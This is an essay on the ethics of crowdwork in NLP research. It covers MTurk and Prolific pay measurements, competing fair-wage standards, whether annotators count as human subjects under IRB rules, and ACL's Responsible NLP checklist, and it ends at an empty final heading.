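# The ethics of crowdwork and annotation at ACL venues

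## What are NLP's crowdworkers paid, and what would be fair?

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, from machine translation to chatbots. Researchers train and test most NLP systems on text or speech that people have labelled, rated or written for the purpose. An annotator is anyone who does that work, including students, linguists and sometimes the researchers themselves. A crowdworker is an annotator who takes the work task by task through an online platform. For years, NLP researchers mostly used Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), which Amazon opened in 2005 and shut down on September 30, 2026.

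Since about 2010, researchers have argued over what they owe crowdworkers, largely at the conferences and in the journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They argued first about pay. *Beyond Fair Pay* (Shmueli et al., 2021) gathered several of the questions that followed, including whether a project needs approval from an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on human subjects before it begins.

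### How a platform job works

A requester, usually a researcher or company, splits a job into small tasks, writes instructions and sets a price for each task. MTurk called each one a human intelligence task, or HIT. The requester also restricts who may do the tasks. On MTurk the usual filters were the worker's country, the number of their tasks that earlier requesters had approved, and the percentage of their submissions approved. A worker who qualifies can finish the task, or return it unfinished and lose only the time already spent. The requester then either approves the result, which releases the payment, or rejects it. A rejection leaves the worker unpaid and lowers their approval rate, which can shut them out of later tasks.

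Callison-Burch and Dredze (2010) pointed out in *Creating Speech and Language Data With Amazon's Mechanical Turk* that MTurk requesters could download work even after rejecting it, so a dishonest requester could take the labels without paying. Platform terms typically class workers as independent contractors, and Johnston, Silberman and Woodcock (2021) explain in *Academia and the Ethics of Crowdsourced Research* that this leaves them without a right to the minimum wage. Prolific, a rival platform popular with academics, requires requesters to estimate how long a task takes and pay at least a minimum hourly rate.

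### Cheap data and its first critics

Callison-Burch and Dredze wrote enthusiastically about MTurk. They had organised a workshop at the 2010 conference of the ACL's North American chapter (NAACL), giving 35 teams $100 each in MTurk credit and ten days to spend it on a labelling task of their choice. The workshop included 24 of the resulting papers, on subjects from Arabic nicknames to medical terms, and the organisers put the total cost at $2,400. One of them thought that labels this cheap removed much of the reason to develop methods that learn without labels, but the other, who worked on such methods, disagreed.

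They also described with admiration an earlier project in which workers spent more than 140 hours producing 21,000 labels for just over $25, or about 18 cents an hour. They answered the suspicion that MTurk was a "digital sweatshop" with Panos Ipeirotis's survey of 1,000 workers, which found that 47% lived in the United States and 34% in India, and that most spent under eight hours a week on the site and earned under $10. Where workers live has little bearing on whether their pay is fair, but their hours and earnings are more relevant, since a low wage matters less if people are filling idle evenings.

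In *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011) put the mean wage below $2 an hour, with one estimate at $1.25. They also made a rough estimate of how many of MTurk's more than 500,000 registered workers were active. A tracking website counted 700,000 tasks a week. Its creator suggested multiplying that by 1.7 to include tasks that came and went too fast for the tracker, and by 5 because several workers usually do the same task, which gives 5.95 million. The 1,000 workers in Ipeirotis's survey reported doing between 138,654 and 395,106 tasks a week in total. At that rate, 5.95 million tasks would take between 15,059 and 42,912 workers. The multiplier of 5 is a guess, and using 3 instead would cut both ends of the range by two fifths, but no plausible correction brings the figure near 500,000.

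Only 20% of the workers surveyed said they used MTurk to kill time. In answer to a separate question, 20% said it was their primary source of income and 50% said it was a secondary one. Those who relied on it as their primary source did more than a third of all the tasks. Fort and colleagues concluded that a large part of the output came from people for whom MTurk was labour, though they did not claim this was true of everyone on the site. In a follow-up with new co-authors, *Crowdsourcing for Language Resource Development*, Fort, Adda and colleagues (2014) added a simpler argument. Agencies had long employed salaried staff to transcribe and translate speech, so the same task on a website is still a job.

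Fort, Adda and Cohen explained the low pay using the economist George Akerlof's 1970 account of a used-car market in which buyers cannot tell good cars from "lemons". Buyers offer less to allow for the risk, owners of good cars withdraw, and the average car gets worse. On MTurk, they argued, requesters could not tell careful workers from spammers who clicked at random or ran scripts, so they offered little to everyone. Careful workers left, naive newcomers replaced them, and pay stayed low. Fort, Adda and Cohen rejected the more obvious explanation, that too many people wanted the work, because requesters had trouble finding speakers of particular languages and getting large batches done. That objection is only half convincing, since workers did take millions of tasks a week at those prices. If the lemons explanation is right, low pay is poor evidence of what the work is worth, and better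 ways of recognising good workers ought to raise pay.

They also worried that once researchers boasted of labelling a dataset for under $100, funding agencies would come to expect ten or a hundred times as much data for the same grant. A team that hired trained annotators at normal wages would then struggle to get funded at all.

As alternatives, they proposed semi-automatic labelling, better tools, games that yield labels as a by-product, and platforms such as Samasource that guaranteed a minimum payment. They also suggested that the ACL explore a platform of its own and that funders require IRB approval and fair labour practices. The 2014 paper gave figures for semi-automatic labelling. A program trained on 50 hand-labelled sentences can make a first pass at marking parts of speech, after which experts need about 100 hours to finish a corpus of 10,000 sentences. Crowd labour was not always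 cheap, either. In one Korean transcription job, the requesters raised pay from $5 to $35 an hour because speakers were hard to find.

### What workers have earned

On a piece-rate platform, a worker's hourly wage depends heavily on which minutes are counted. A requester who expects a task to take 4 minutes and wants to pay $15 an hour would price it at 15 × 4/60 = $1.00. If the worker also spends 2 unpaid minutes finding the task, they earn $1.00 for six minutes, or $10 an hour. To pay $15 an hour for all six minutes, the requester would have to offer $1.50. At the $1.00 price, if requesters also reject one such task in twenty, the average drops to $9.50 an hour.

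*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018) is the most thorough historical measurement, covering 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks. Callison-Burch, of the 2010 workshop, was a co-author. The median wage was about $2 an hour, and 4% of workers earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but low-paying requesters posted far more of the work. A researcher might therefore believe, from what colleagues paid, that pay was decent, while workers saw mostly low-paid tasks. In *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work* (2021), 100 workers used a browser plugin to log their time for a week. A third of that time was unpaid, and the median wage was $3.76 an hour even counting only the paid time.

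These figures describe a platform that no longer exists, and the measurements from 2025 and 2026 are of other kinds. Fairwork (2025), a project based in Oxford and Berlin that rates labour platforms, found evidence at only 4 of 16 platforms that most workers earned their local minimum wage. MTurk scored 0 out of 10 overall, and Prolific scored 5 but did not get the point for minimum wage. A missing point means that Fairwork lacked evidence of adequate pay, which is weaker than proof of low pay. But 31.2% of the 776 workers Fairwork surveyed reported cases of not being paid at all.

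*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, surveyed 160 US data workers from April to July 2025. Respondents earned a median of $15 per paid hour and worked a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. A worker at both medians who also waits three unpaid hours a week earns about $13.60 an hour, and one who waits eight earns about $11.75. A union ran the survey and circulated it through worker networks, which probably attracted discontented workers. Most respondents also worked for contractors such as Telus and GlobalLogic, so the $15 median is not directly comparable with the earlier MTurk figures.

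Academic requesters now tend to report rates well above the old medians. *To Each Their Own* (2025), an experiment on Prolific, paid the equivalent of $12 to $17 an hour, and *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) offered $1.00 for five minutes of transcription, or $12 an hour before bonuses. Neither is an NLP paper, and neither figure counts the time workers spend looking for tasks. Advertised rates for specialist work vary widely. *The AI Training Rate Card*, compiled by the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, put the median for law, medicine and finance tasks in early December 2026 at $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another. These are advertised rates, not earnings, and few annotators are ever paid the higher one.

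### The cost of getting past the filters

On MTurk, workers with a track record could get better-paid tasks, as we would expect if requesters pay badly because they cannot recognise good workers. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (Kummerfeld, 2021) found that tasks open only to workers with a certain number of approvals paid a median of $4.14 an hour, against $2.54 for all tasks. It was also the first paper to measure the work needed to qualify for them. A common threshold was 5,000 approvals, and to reach it a newcomer had to do thousands of the tasks that experienced workers avoided.

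Kummerfeld used workers' Reddit threads to estimate how long they spend on poorly paid tasks before they qualify for better-paid ones. Answers ranged from a month to a year, with a median of 2.25 months. He describes this as full-time effort in the abstract, but his calculation assumes 20 hours a week, or almost 200 hours in all, which is about five weeks of full-time work. The evidence is a handful of forum posts, so it supports the general claim that workers spend weeks on poorly paid tasks better than it supports any exact number.

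His test of whether the filters work is firmer. He divided workers into 15 groups of about 15 by approval count and approval rate, and gave them two tasks: marking which phrases in a document refer to the same entity (coreference), and rating the sentiment of short texts. Workers with approval rates below 99% consistently did badly on both tasks. The effect of approval count was less clear. On coreference, workers with more approvals did better, but more of them also opened the task and returned it, so the weaker ones may have dropped out. On sentiment, the relationship between approval count and performance was U-shaped. When he then ran the coreference task with a threshold of 1,000 approvals and a 99% approval rate, 60 of 92 workers met his standard.

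He recommends dropping the approval-count filter or testing how low it can go. A short paid trial open to nearly everyone, followed by the main task for those who did well, serves the same purpose as the filter. He also saw that his result could lead requesters to rely on the 99% approval rate instead, which would make each unfair rejection more harmful, especially to newcomers. A worker with 100 submissions falls below 99% at the second rejection, while a worker with 5,000 does so at the fifty-first. Requesters still use such filters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a study of the human preferences used to train AI models, required MTurk workers to have a 99% approval rate, though only 100 completed tasks.

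### What workers told researchers

For *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) surveyed MTurk workers and kept 148 of 207 responses after discarding those that were spam or incomplete. The lowest hourly rate at which respondents would take a task averaged $13.72, with a median of $12, six times what Hara and colleagues had measured. Surprisingly, 70.4% said they earned more on MTurk than they would elsewhere.

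The sample explains some of this. Huang and colleagues surveyed only the first 207 US workers to reach a task that paid about $15 an hour. People who spot such a task quickly are likely to be good at finding well-paid work, and anyone with a better job elsewhere had less reason to be on MTurk that week. So the 70.4% applies to workers who had stayed on MTurk and found the task quickly. A self-selected sample like this can show that a practice has a side effect requesters had not considered, but not how common the effect is among all workers.

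Workers in the survey complained of rejections without explanation, and 22.4% said that a requester had unfairly rejected their work for being too quick. When a task imposed a minimum time, 41.5% did something else until the time ran out. Many admitted to giving false answers about themselves, including 52.0% about their age and 41.5% about their gender, which should trouble anyone who publishes an analysis of labels by annotators' demographics. Before seeing sensitive material, 43.4% preferred a general content warning and 30.9% preferred a specific one that names the kind of content, such as homophobia. Few studies provide specific warnings.

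### Which wage is fair?

The pay workers will accept is a weak guide to what is fair. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a thesis on crowdsourcing and misinformation, MTurk workers named about $13 an hour as acceptable for longer studies, Prolific workers $10.50, and Toloka workers $8.50. These answers depend on what workers are used to and what other options they have. The same goes for the 70.4%. An offer can be the best a person has and still be low. Kauffman (2026), who took up MTurk work when a serious illness kept her at home, answers the claim that workers chose low pay in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, saying that she "had no meaningful choice."

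There are three outside standards for fair pay. Fairwork uses the minimum wage where the worker lives. This follows local prices and law, but it lets a laboratory in a rich country recruit abroad and pay a fraction of its own country's minimum for the same label. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) quotes the ethics code of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which uses the minimum wage in the data collector's country. This removes the incentive to recruit where the minimum is lower, but a requester in a poor country could pay US workers less than US law allows an employer to pay. Using whichever minimum is higher solves both problems.

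A national minimum wage can be a low benchmark, because states may set higher ones. *Same Words, Different Judgments* reports paying $12 an hour, "above the US federal minimum wage". In 2025 a Missouri worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that his state's minimum was $13.75 and about to rise to $15.

The third standard is a living wage, enough to meet ordinary costs where one lives. The case for it is strongest when annotation is a person's main income, as it was for 58% of Fairwork's respondents. It is also the hardest standard to apply, because it varies by region and household. US researchers use $15 an hour as a stand-in. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* uses that figure because people commonly recommend it as a better federal minimum wage. Huang and colleagues also recommend it, but note that inflation will make it outdated.

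Whatever the standard, the requester has to convert it into a price per task by estimating how long the task takes, and the estimate can be wrong. Kummerfeld aimed to pay $12 an hour for both a coreference task and a sentiment task. Workers who reported their earnings made between $7.88 and $14.59 an hour on coreference and between $22.15 and $50.53 on sentiment. Many researchers set the price from the median time in a pilot, so about half the pilot's workers earn less than the target. Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2022) found that 23.5% of workers earned less than the intended wage across three flat-rate surveys. A requester who intends the standard as a minimum has to base the price on the slower workers' times or pay those workers a bonus afterwards.

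### Would higher pay backfire?

Callison-Burch and Dredze reported that better pay could tempt cheats. When they offered $1 for an Urdu translation, some workers pasted the text into a translation program. They reduced the cheating by showing the Urdu as an image, which workers could not copy and paste. Huang and colleagues heard a related complaint that very high pay draws spammers, and that careful workers then rush to get their share before the batch runs out. Their evidence for this is mostly individual comments, and they still recommend about $15. Kummerfeld's better-paid task did not produce better work from workers with low approval rates, which suggests that higher pay cannot replace screening. These findings are a reason not to pay far above the going rate without checking who takes the task, but they are not a reason to pay less than a minimum wage.

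Another objection is that criticism of platforms leads to boycotts, which take income from people who need it. Johnston and colleagues agree that boycotts hurt workers, and conclude that researchers should stay on the platforms and pay more. The closure of MTurk supports their point that workers are harmed when they lose this income. Workers had about a month's notice, and Kauffman describes people losing income they had relied on for years.

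With a fixed budget, paying more buys fewer labels. A requester with $1,500 gets 200 hours of work at $7.50 an hour and 100 hours at $15. Platform fees aside, workers receive $1,500 in both cases, but at the higher rate they work 100 fewer hours for it. Some will miss out on tasks they would have taken, but the main effect is a smaller dataset. Many researchers say they would accept this. In Johnston and colleagues' 2018 and 2021 surveys, most academic requesters were willing to commit publicly to a minimum hourly wage.

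## Is fair pay enough, or are crowdworkers also research subjects?

In *Beyond Fair Pay*, Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021) disputed what they saw as the consensus in NLP that requesters who pay at least the minimum wage have no other ethical issues to worry about and, with a few exceptions, don't need IRB approval. Slides from a Carnegie Mellon University course, for instance, told students that "paid labeling does not require IRB approval".

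A search of all 6,776 papers accepted from 2015 to 2020 at ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, three leading NLP conferences, found 703 that used crowdworkers. Only 122 of those (17%) discussed pay, and many gave the cost of the dataset without an hourly wage. The share of crowdsourcing papers that discussed pay rose from 7% in 2015 to 23% in 2020. Only 14 (2%) mentioned an IRB approval or exemption, none of them before 2017.

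In 43% of the tasks, workers evaluated text, often by rating a program's output for qualities such as fluency. In 34%, they labelled existing data. Some labels are objective, such as whether a word is a noun, while others depend on the labeller, such as whether a tweet is sarcastic. In the remaining 23%, workers produced something new, such as a caption, a translation or a story.

### Risks that pay does not remove

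A worker can earn a good wage and still come to harm, and Shmueli and colleagues describe five ways this can happen. Violent or hateful text can distress the workers who read it. Workers can reveal sensitive facts about themselves without meaning to. Researchers can unknowingly hire people whom research rules treat as vulnerable, or expose a worker's identity. Finally, tasks designed as games might encourage addictive behaviour. This last risk has the least evidence, since Shmueli and colleagues name no NLP worker who became addicted.

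Vulnerable workers are a more serious concern. US rules count economically disadvantaged people as vulnerable, and many people do crowdwork because they need the money. The rules also count children as vulnerable, and researchers cannot easily check workers' ages online, as the false ages in Huang and colleagues' survey show.

How much workers reveal about themselves depends partly on the task. Shmueli and colleagues rated the risk as follows:

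| Task type | Example | Risk of exposing sensitive information |
|---|---|---|
| Objective labelling | Marking parts of speech | Low |
| Subjective labelling | Judging whether a post is hateful | Medium |
| Evaluation | Rating a story for originality | Medium |
| Production | Writing a story about a set of photographs | High |

These ratings are judgements, and they leave out what a requester can learn before the task begins. MTurk let requesters filter workers by financial situation or political affiliation, so anyone who used such a filter learned that information about every worker who passed it.

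Crowdworkers are less anonymous than many researchers assume. MTurk gave each worker a permanent ID of 14 letters and digits, and sent it to the requester with every finished task. Lease and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that Amazon used the same ID for the worker's account on its other sites, so a web search for it could turn up the worker's product reviews, and sometimes their identity. Some researchers published these IDs anyway, including Gao, Xu and Callison-Burch (2015), who ranked their workers by ID in a figure. Researchers can avoid exposing workers this way by replacing each ID with an invented one and keeping no way of converting it back, but IDs already in print remain there after MTurk's closure.

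### Rules written for medicine

Rules that grew out of medical scandals determine whether anyone outside the project has to consider these risks. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed the course of syphilis in 399 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. It had promised them free health care but left them untreated, even after penicillin became available. In 1974 Congress set up a commission on research ethics, whose Belmont Report named three principles.

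- **Respect for persons:** people should decide for themselves whether to take part, and those less able to decide need protection.
- **Beneficence:** researchers should weigh the benefits of a study against its risks.
- **Justice:** the burdens and benefits of research should fall fairly.

In a hate-speech project, respect for persons would mean telling workers before they accept the task what they will read. Beneficence would mean asking whether the dataset is worth the workers' distress. Justice would mean asking whether the people who read the abuse will benefit from the resulting filter.

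The Common Rule, a US federal regulation issued in 1991 and revised in 2018, turned these principles into law. It binds federally funded research, but almost all US universities apply it to their other studies of people too. Under the rule, a project needs an IRB only if it is research and involves human subjects. Research means a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher does either of two things:

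- obtains information through intervention or interaction, and uses, studies or analyses it
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information

Crowdsourcing for a university NLP project almost always counts as research, even if the results are never published. Coursework is the main exception, and most company projects fall outside the rule. Requesters also interact with workers and use the information they send back. It is harder to decide whether that information is about the worker. Shmueli and colleagues cite University of Washington guidance that questions about what people think, or how they do something, are usually about the person, while questions about unrelated facts are not.

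When a worker marks "run" as a noun in "a morning run", the answer is a fact about English, so part-of-speech tagging seems to involve no human subjects. But MTurk also reported how long each task took, and a researcher who analyses those times is arguably studying the worker.

Hate-speech labelling, by contrast, seems to make workers research subjects, because the requester asks what they think of a post and their answers may indicate their politics.

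Story writing is harder to classify. A story about a set of photographs may reveal a good deal about the worker who wrote it, though it is neither a fact about the world nor a direct statement of opinion. Shmueli and colleagues ask whether such a story is information about the worker and leave the question open. They conclude that the status of crowdworkers is sometimes "a gray area".

### Data from workers and data about workers

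*Ethical Research Protocols for Social Media Health Research* (Benton, Coppersmith and Dredze, 2017) had answered more simply that people who annotate text to train a model are not human subjects, because the research does not study what the annotators do. Annotators might be subjects if researchers watched them annotate to learn how people interpret language. The paper advised researchers to ask the IRB when in doubt. Dredze had also helped organise the 2010 MTurk workshop.

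On this view, whether crowdworkers are research subjects depends on the purpose of the study, so hate-speech labelling is no different from part-of-speech tagging. Shmueli and colleagues object that a label can reveal something about the worker regardless of how the researcher plans to use it. The wording of the rule gives them some support, since it covers information that a researcher merely uses, and training a model on someone's opinion is a use.

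Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) give the fullest answer in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*. They ask whether the data is about the workers or merely comes from them, and whether the analysis is about the workers. In one of Kaushik's experiments, one group of workers earned 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and another earned the same rate plus 15 cents for each question that fooled an AI model. The workers were human subjects because the researchers compared the two groups' questions to see how the set-up had changed the workers' behaviour. Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea's workers were also human subjects, because each was asked for seven truths and seven lies to study how deception varies with age and gender.

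They argue that ordinary labelling is different because researchers often do it themselves. One team marked the passages that justified a document's label, and another hired crowdworkers for the same kind of work. An activity should fall in the same category whoever performs it. Researchers who label their own data are not experimenting on themselves, so crowdworkers who do the same work are extra members of the research team. Otherwise every laboratory assistant who passed a measurement to a colleague would be a human subject, which would be absurd.

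This argument is persuasive for part-of-speech tagging. It is weaker for hate speech, where requesters may hire crowdworkers to get opinions other than their own. Still, the distinction between data from workers and data about them gives usable answers in the harder cases. Hate-speech labels pooled to train a filter and stories used to train a storytelling program are data from workers. The data is about the workers when a study compares the labels of conservatives and liberals, or examines how age affects storytelling.

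Shmueli and colleagues describe a grey area, so Kaushik and colleagues overstate their position in saying that they treat all crowdworkers as human subjects. One passage comes close, however. In it, Shmueli and colleagues argue that a worker ID is identifiable private information, because it is linked to a name, email address and bank account, and that obtaining one is enough to require an initial review. MTurk sent the ID with every completed task, so this requirement would cover nearly every study on the platform, including part-of-speech tagging. Replacing the IDs afterwards does not quite solve the problem, because the requester has already received the real ones. But laboratories also hold their own employees' bank details, and nobody thinks that makes the employees research subjects.

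IRBs also disagree with each other. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College as saying that interviews about things or policies, such as cafeteria menus, may not count as human-subjects research. Loyola University applies the term to any project that interacts with participants and publishes the data. The same labelling job could therefore need review at Loyola but not at Whittier.

Even if crowdworkers are best seen as part of the research team, they lack the employment contract and legal protections that a laboratory assistant usually has. Kaushik and colleagues want labour and workplace-safety rules to protect crowdworkers who are not human subjects, but platforms' contractor terms keep many of those rules from applying. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, would include crowdworkers as research participants, partly because oversight could protect their wellbeing.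 That is a good reason to extend human-subjects rules to crowdworkers, but it does not settle whether the current rules already cover them.

### Splitting a study to avoid review

The Common Rule assumes that the people who collect data will also analyse it. In NLP, one team often releases a dataset and others decide later which research questions to study with it. Kaushik and colleagues give the example of three teams that published crowdsourced datasets with an anonymous identifier for each worker. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) then used the data to study the workers. They found that models trained on some workers' text did poorly on text by other workers, and trained models to predict which worker had written a given text.

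The original teams may not have needed review, because they did not study the workers. Geva and colleagues may not have needed it either, because they never interacted with anyone and the data was anonymous. If one team had done both, it would have needed IRB review. A single team could even split the work this way deliberately, by collecting everything under one protocol and analysing the anonymised data about workers under another.

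Anonymity protects workers from some later uses of their data, but not from how researchers treat them while collecting it. In one study that Kaushik and colleagues mention, workers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The researchers also created a taxonomy of offensive language, which someone could later use to infer how readily particular workers used such language.

Kaushik and colleagues ask researchers to work out with their IRB, in advance, which data will be about workers, and to return if their research questions change. They say IRBs should not automatically treat all crowdwork as human-subjects research, and should consider related studies together. They also ask the federal Office for Human Research Protections to explain what "about" means and to add "releases" to the rule after "uses, studies, analyzes". A team would then need approval before collecting data it planned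 to publish if others could use that data to study the workers.

That change would close the gap between separate teams but not the one within a single team, so Kaushik and colleagues also want IRBs to review related studies together. Many NLP datasets could support some question about the workers who made them, so adding "releases" might also cover much of the ordinary labelling that they want to leave out. Clearer guidance has also been hard to produce. In July 2022, SACHRP (2022), a committee that advises the US health department on research ethics, discussed when AI research meets the "about whom" test, but its members could not agree even on a short background description of AI.

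### Who decides?

Benton, Shmueli and Kaushik and their colleagues all agree that researchers cannot exempt themselves. Many low-risk studies of human subjects qualify for an exemption, which spares them a full review, but only the IRB or another official named by the institution can grant it. Shmueli and colleagues correct several related mistakes:

- Paying people does not remove the need for review, since studies often pay their subjects.
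- Anonymous data may still require review if it is about people the researcher interacted with.
- A decision not to publish makes no difference. Universities do vary in how they treat coursework that later becomes research. The University of Michigan lets students apply afterwards, while Winthrop University does not, so they may have to collect the data again.

Most of this matters only if the workers are human subjects. As Benton and colleagues note, research without human subjects needs neither IRB approval nor an exemption. A researcher who decides that annotators are not subjects may therefore never contact an IRB, and nobody checks the decision.

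In recent answers to the NeurIPS ethics checklist, authors make that decision on very different grounds. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) describes its annotation as "innocuous" and concludes that it needs no IRB approval. Low risk is a reason for an IRB to grant an exemption, but authors should not assume one themselves. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) says that its annotators were salaried staff and not external human subjects. They may well have been part of the research team, but a salary alone does not establish that.

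*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives a better reason. Its annotators rated synthetic policies and public test items, the study collected no personal data from them, and the institution's guidelines do not require review for such work. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which used university faculty as annotators, acknowledges that it documents no decision by the institution and claims no exemption. Four papers are too few to show how common any of these answers is.

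### Would more review help?

Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, searched the ACL's online archive for terms such as "review board" and "consent form". Researchers had sought ethical approval for fewer than 0.8% of papers published since 2006 and just under 1.3% of those published since 2016. Santy and colleagues then read the 58 relevant papers that were not from workshops. Researchers had sought approval for collecting data in 24 of these, for annotation in 20, and for reusing an existing dataset in only one. Some researchers may have sought approval without reporting it, but Santy and colleagues thought this very unlikely from their own experience.

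*The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (Hawkins and Mittelstadt, 2023) looked only at papers that used crowdworkers. The share that disclosed ethics review was 10% at NeurIPS, 42% at CHI (the main conference on human-computer interaction) and 72% in psychology journals. About 35% of all CHI papers mentioned review, but comparing NLP papers with them is less fair, because most CHI papers include a user study and most NLP papers hire nobody.

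Much of the remaining gap comes from differences in the kind of work. Papers that studied workers' behaviour disclosed review at nearly the same rate at NeurIPS (10 of 22) and CHI (23 of 49). Only 5 of the other 121 NeurIPS papers did so. Many authors therefore seem to follow something like Benton's distinction, although the numbers are small and none of the nine behavioural papers at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, disclosed review.

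Shmueli and colleagues themselves worried that requiring review for all crowdwork might have a "chilling effect" on universities, especially those with slow ethics committees, and put them at a disadvantage to companies. Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky (2021) reported in *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* that an IRB protocol can take weeks and sometimes months, which is a long delay for a labelling job that takes an afternoon. The volume of applications is less of a problem. In 2020, when NAACL did not meet, ACL and EMNLP accepted 180 crowdsourcing papers between them, which means few applications per university even after allowing for rejected papers and other venues. A quick route to exemption would address most of the concern without leaving authors to judge their own projects.

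IRB approval does not guarantee good treatment, either. NAACL's ethics committee sometimes objected to annotators' pay or to the use of data in studies whose authors reported IRB approval. In later lecture slides, Emily Bender, who co-chaired the committee, listed other gaps in IRB oversight: the people whom language technology affects often do not meet the definition of a human subject, much research happens outside federally funded universities, and researchers who should apply for review often don't (Bender, 2024).

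A US rule is also an awkward standard for a worldwide field. Shmueli and colleagues, who all worked in Taiwan, point out that many countries have modelled their regulations on the American one. Practice still varies, and Santy and colleagues found that 47 of 5,368 US papers from 2012 to 2020 mentioned review, compared with 2 of 2,350 from China. Some authors have no IRB at all, and Hakkani-Tur and colleagues suggested that the ACL might run one for them. *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (2021) argued instead for minimum expectations across the ACL, because national rules differ and some boards lack the expertise to judge legal compliance.

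*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) tells researchers to get IRB approval or an exemption, and to follow IRB practices even where no IRB has authority. This is sensible advice, and researchers can follow it without first settling whether each worker is a research subject. It is harder to follow without a board to explain those practices. *Locating Risk* (2025), based on interviews with 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks for AI safety and ethics work, found no standard workflow or clear guidance on consent and warnings about risks to workers' wellbeing.

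## What do ACL venues require, and has reporting improved?

A conference reviews a project only after the annotators have finished, whereas an ethics board, where one exists, reviews it before it begins. But a conference can refuse to publish the paper, and it holds authors from every country to the same rules. In March 2020 the ACL adopted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and EMNLP started using the code in its reviewing later that year.

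### From advice to a compulsory checklist

Detailed guidance on pay followed in 2021. Karën Fort and Emily Bender, who chaired NAACL's ethics committee that year, drafted a list of frequently asked questions for authors, and ACL 2021 reused most of it. In ACL's *Ethics FAQ*, the organisers asked anyone presenting a new dataset to describe how they had ensured that annotators were paid fairly "and how fair compensation was determined". They also asked whether an IRB had approved the project. NAACL's reviewers used almost the same question about pay, according to Bender's slides, and could flag a paper for the ethics committee.

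Reviewers flagged 156 of NAACL's 1,967 submissions, some of them by mistake, and the committee reviewed 113. Of the 30 that were not already heading for rejection, the ethics chairs recommended accepting 11 as they stood, accepting 15 on conditions, and rejecting 4 on ethical grounds. The chairs called the importance of fair pay "fairly settled" and wanted every paper that used crowdworkers to explain how the researchers had set the rate.

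Most ACL conferences now take submissions through a shared peer-review system, ACL Rolling Review (ARR). At first, ARR only encouraged authors to complete separate checklists on ethics and reproducibility. In December 2021, it replaced these with a single compulsory Responsible NLP checklist (*Arr Changes December*, 2021). The NAACL 2022 organisers, who led the work, explained that reviewers had been flagging papers inconsistently and too late in the process (NAACL, *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*).

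Conferences did not routinely publish authors' answers to the Responsible NLP Checklist until EMNLP 2025, which included each accepted paper's checklist as an appendix. In ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the organisers extended the rule to later ACL conferences and said they hoped authors would think harder about their answers if anyone could read them.

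### A duty to disclose

Authors who used annotators or other human participants now have to answer yes, no or "not applicable" to five questions. These cover whether they reported or obtained:

- the full instructions, including "disclaimers of any risks to participants or annotators"
- how they recruited and paid people, and whether the pay is "adequate given the participants' demographic", such as their country of residence
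- whether and how people consented to the use of their data
- approval or an exemption from an ethics review board
- the annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics

ACL Rolling Review asks authors to report how much they paid for each task (including bonuses), how they estimated the time it would take, and why they consider the wage fair. Readers can work out an hourly rate from the payment and the time estimate, but not from a statement that workers received "competitive" pay.

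Four of the five questions are about what the paper reports, and only the one on ethics review is about what the researchers did. A team could show workers violent text without any warning and still truthfully answer yes to the first question by printing its instructions in full. ARR's guidance says participants should "ideally" get a warning, but doesn't require one. A team that paid $2 an hour would also meet the duty to disclose if it reported the pay and discussed whether it was adequate.

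The ACL's FAQ, checklist and reviewing guidelines set no minimum rate of pay, but the NeurIPS code of ethics does. The code, presented in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics* (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023), requires authors who use crowdsourcing or contract workers to pay at least the minimum wage in the workers' region. (*Same Words, Different Judgments* quotes a version that refers to the data collector's country instead.) An author can therefore break the NeurIPS rule by paying too little, whereas the ACL's rule on pay is mainly about what the paper reports.

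### Judging pay without national law

Any reviewer can still flag an ACL paper for ethics review over low pay. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* places harm to annotators under a clause of the ACM code about managing people "to enhance the quality of working life". Ethics reviewers must base their objections on that code rather than on national or regional laws, since the authors may live where those laws don't apply.

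In one of ARR's examples of what not to write in a review, the reviewer complains that the authors paid less than £8.91 an hour, the UK minimum wage at the time. ARR suggests asking instead whether annotators earned "a local living minimum wage". It also warns reviewers against objecting just that a paper documents no IRB approval, because the term is American, but they can ask whether the authors worked with an ethics review board.

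It makes sense to stop a British reviewer from applying British wages to work done in India. But a local minimum wage is usually set by law too, so a reviewer who follows ARR's suggestion will probably end up looking one up. ARR's wording also doesn't distinguish the legal minimum from a living wage, and the two can differ greatly.

Suppose a team paid annotators in Britain £5 an hour. The reviewer could find out that this was well below the local minimum wage, but would then have to argue that the team had breached a clause about working life that contains no figure. ARR could explicitly adopt the most workable reading, which is that the minimum wage where the annotators live is evidence of what is fair there, and the minimum in the reviewer's own country is irrelevant.

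### How strictly does anyone enforce it?

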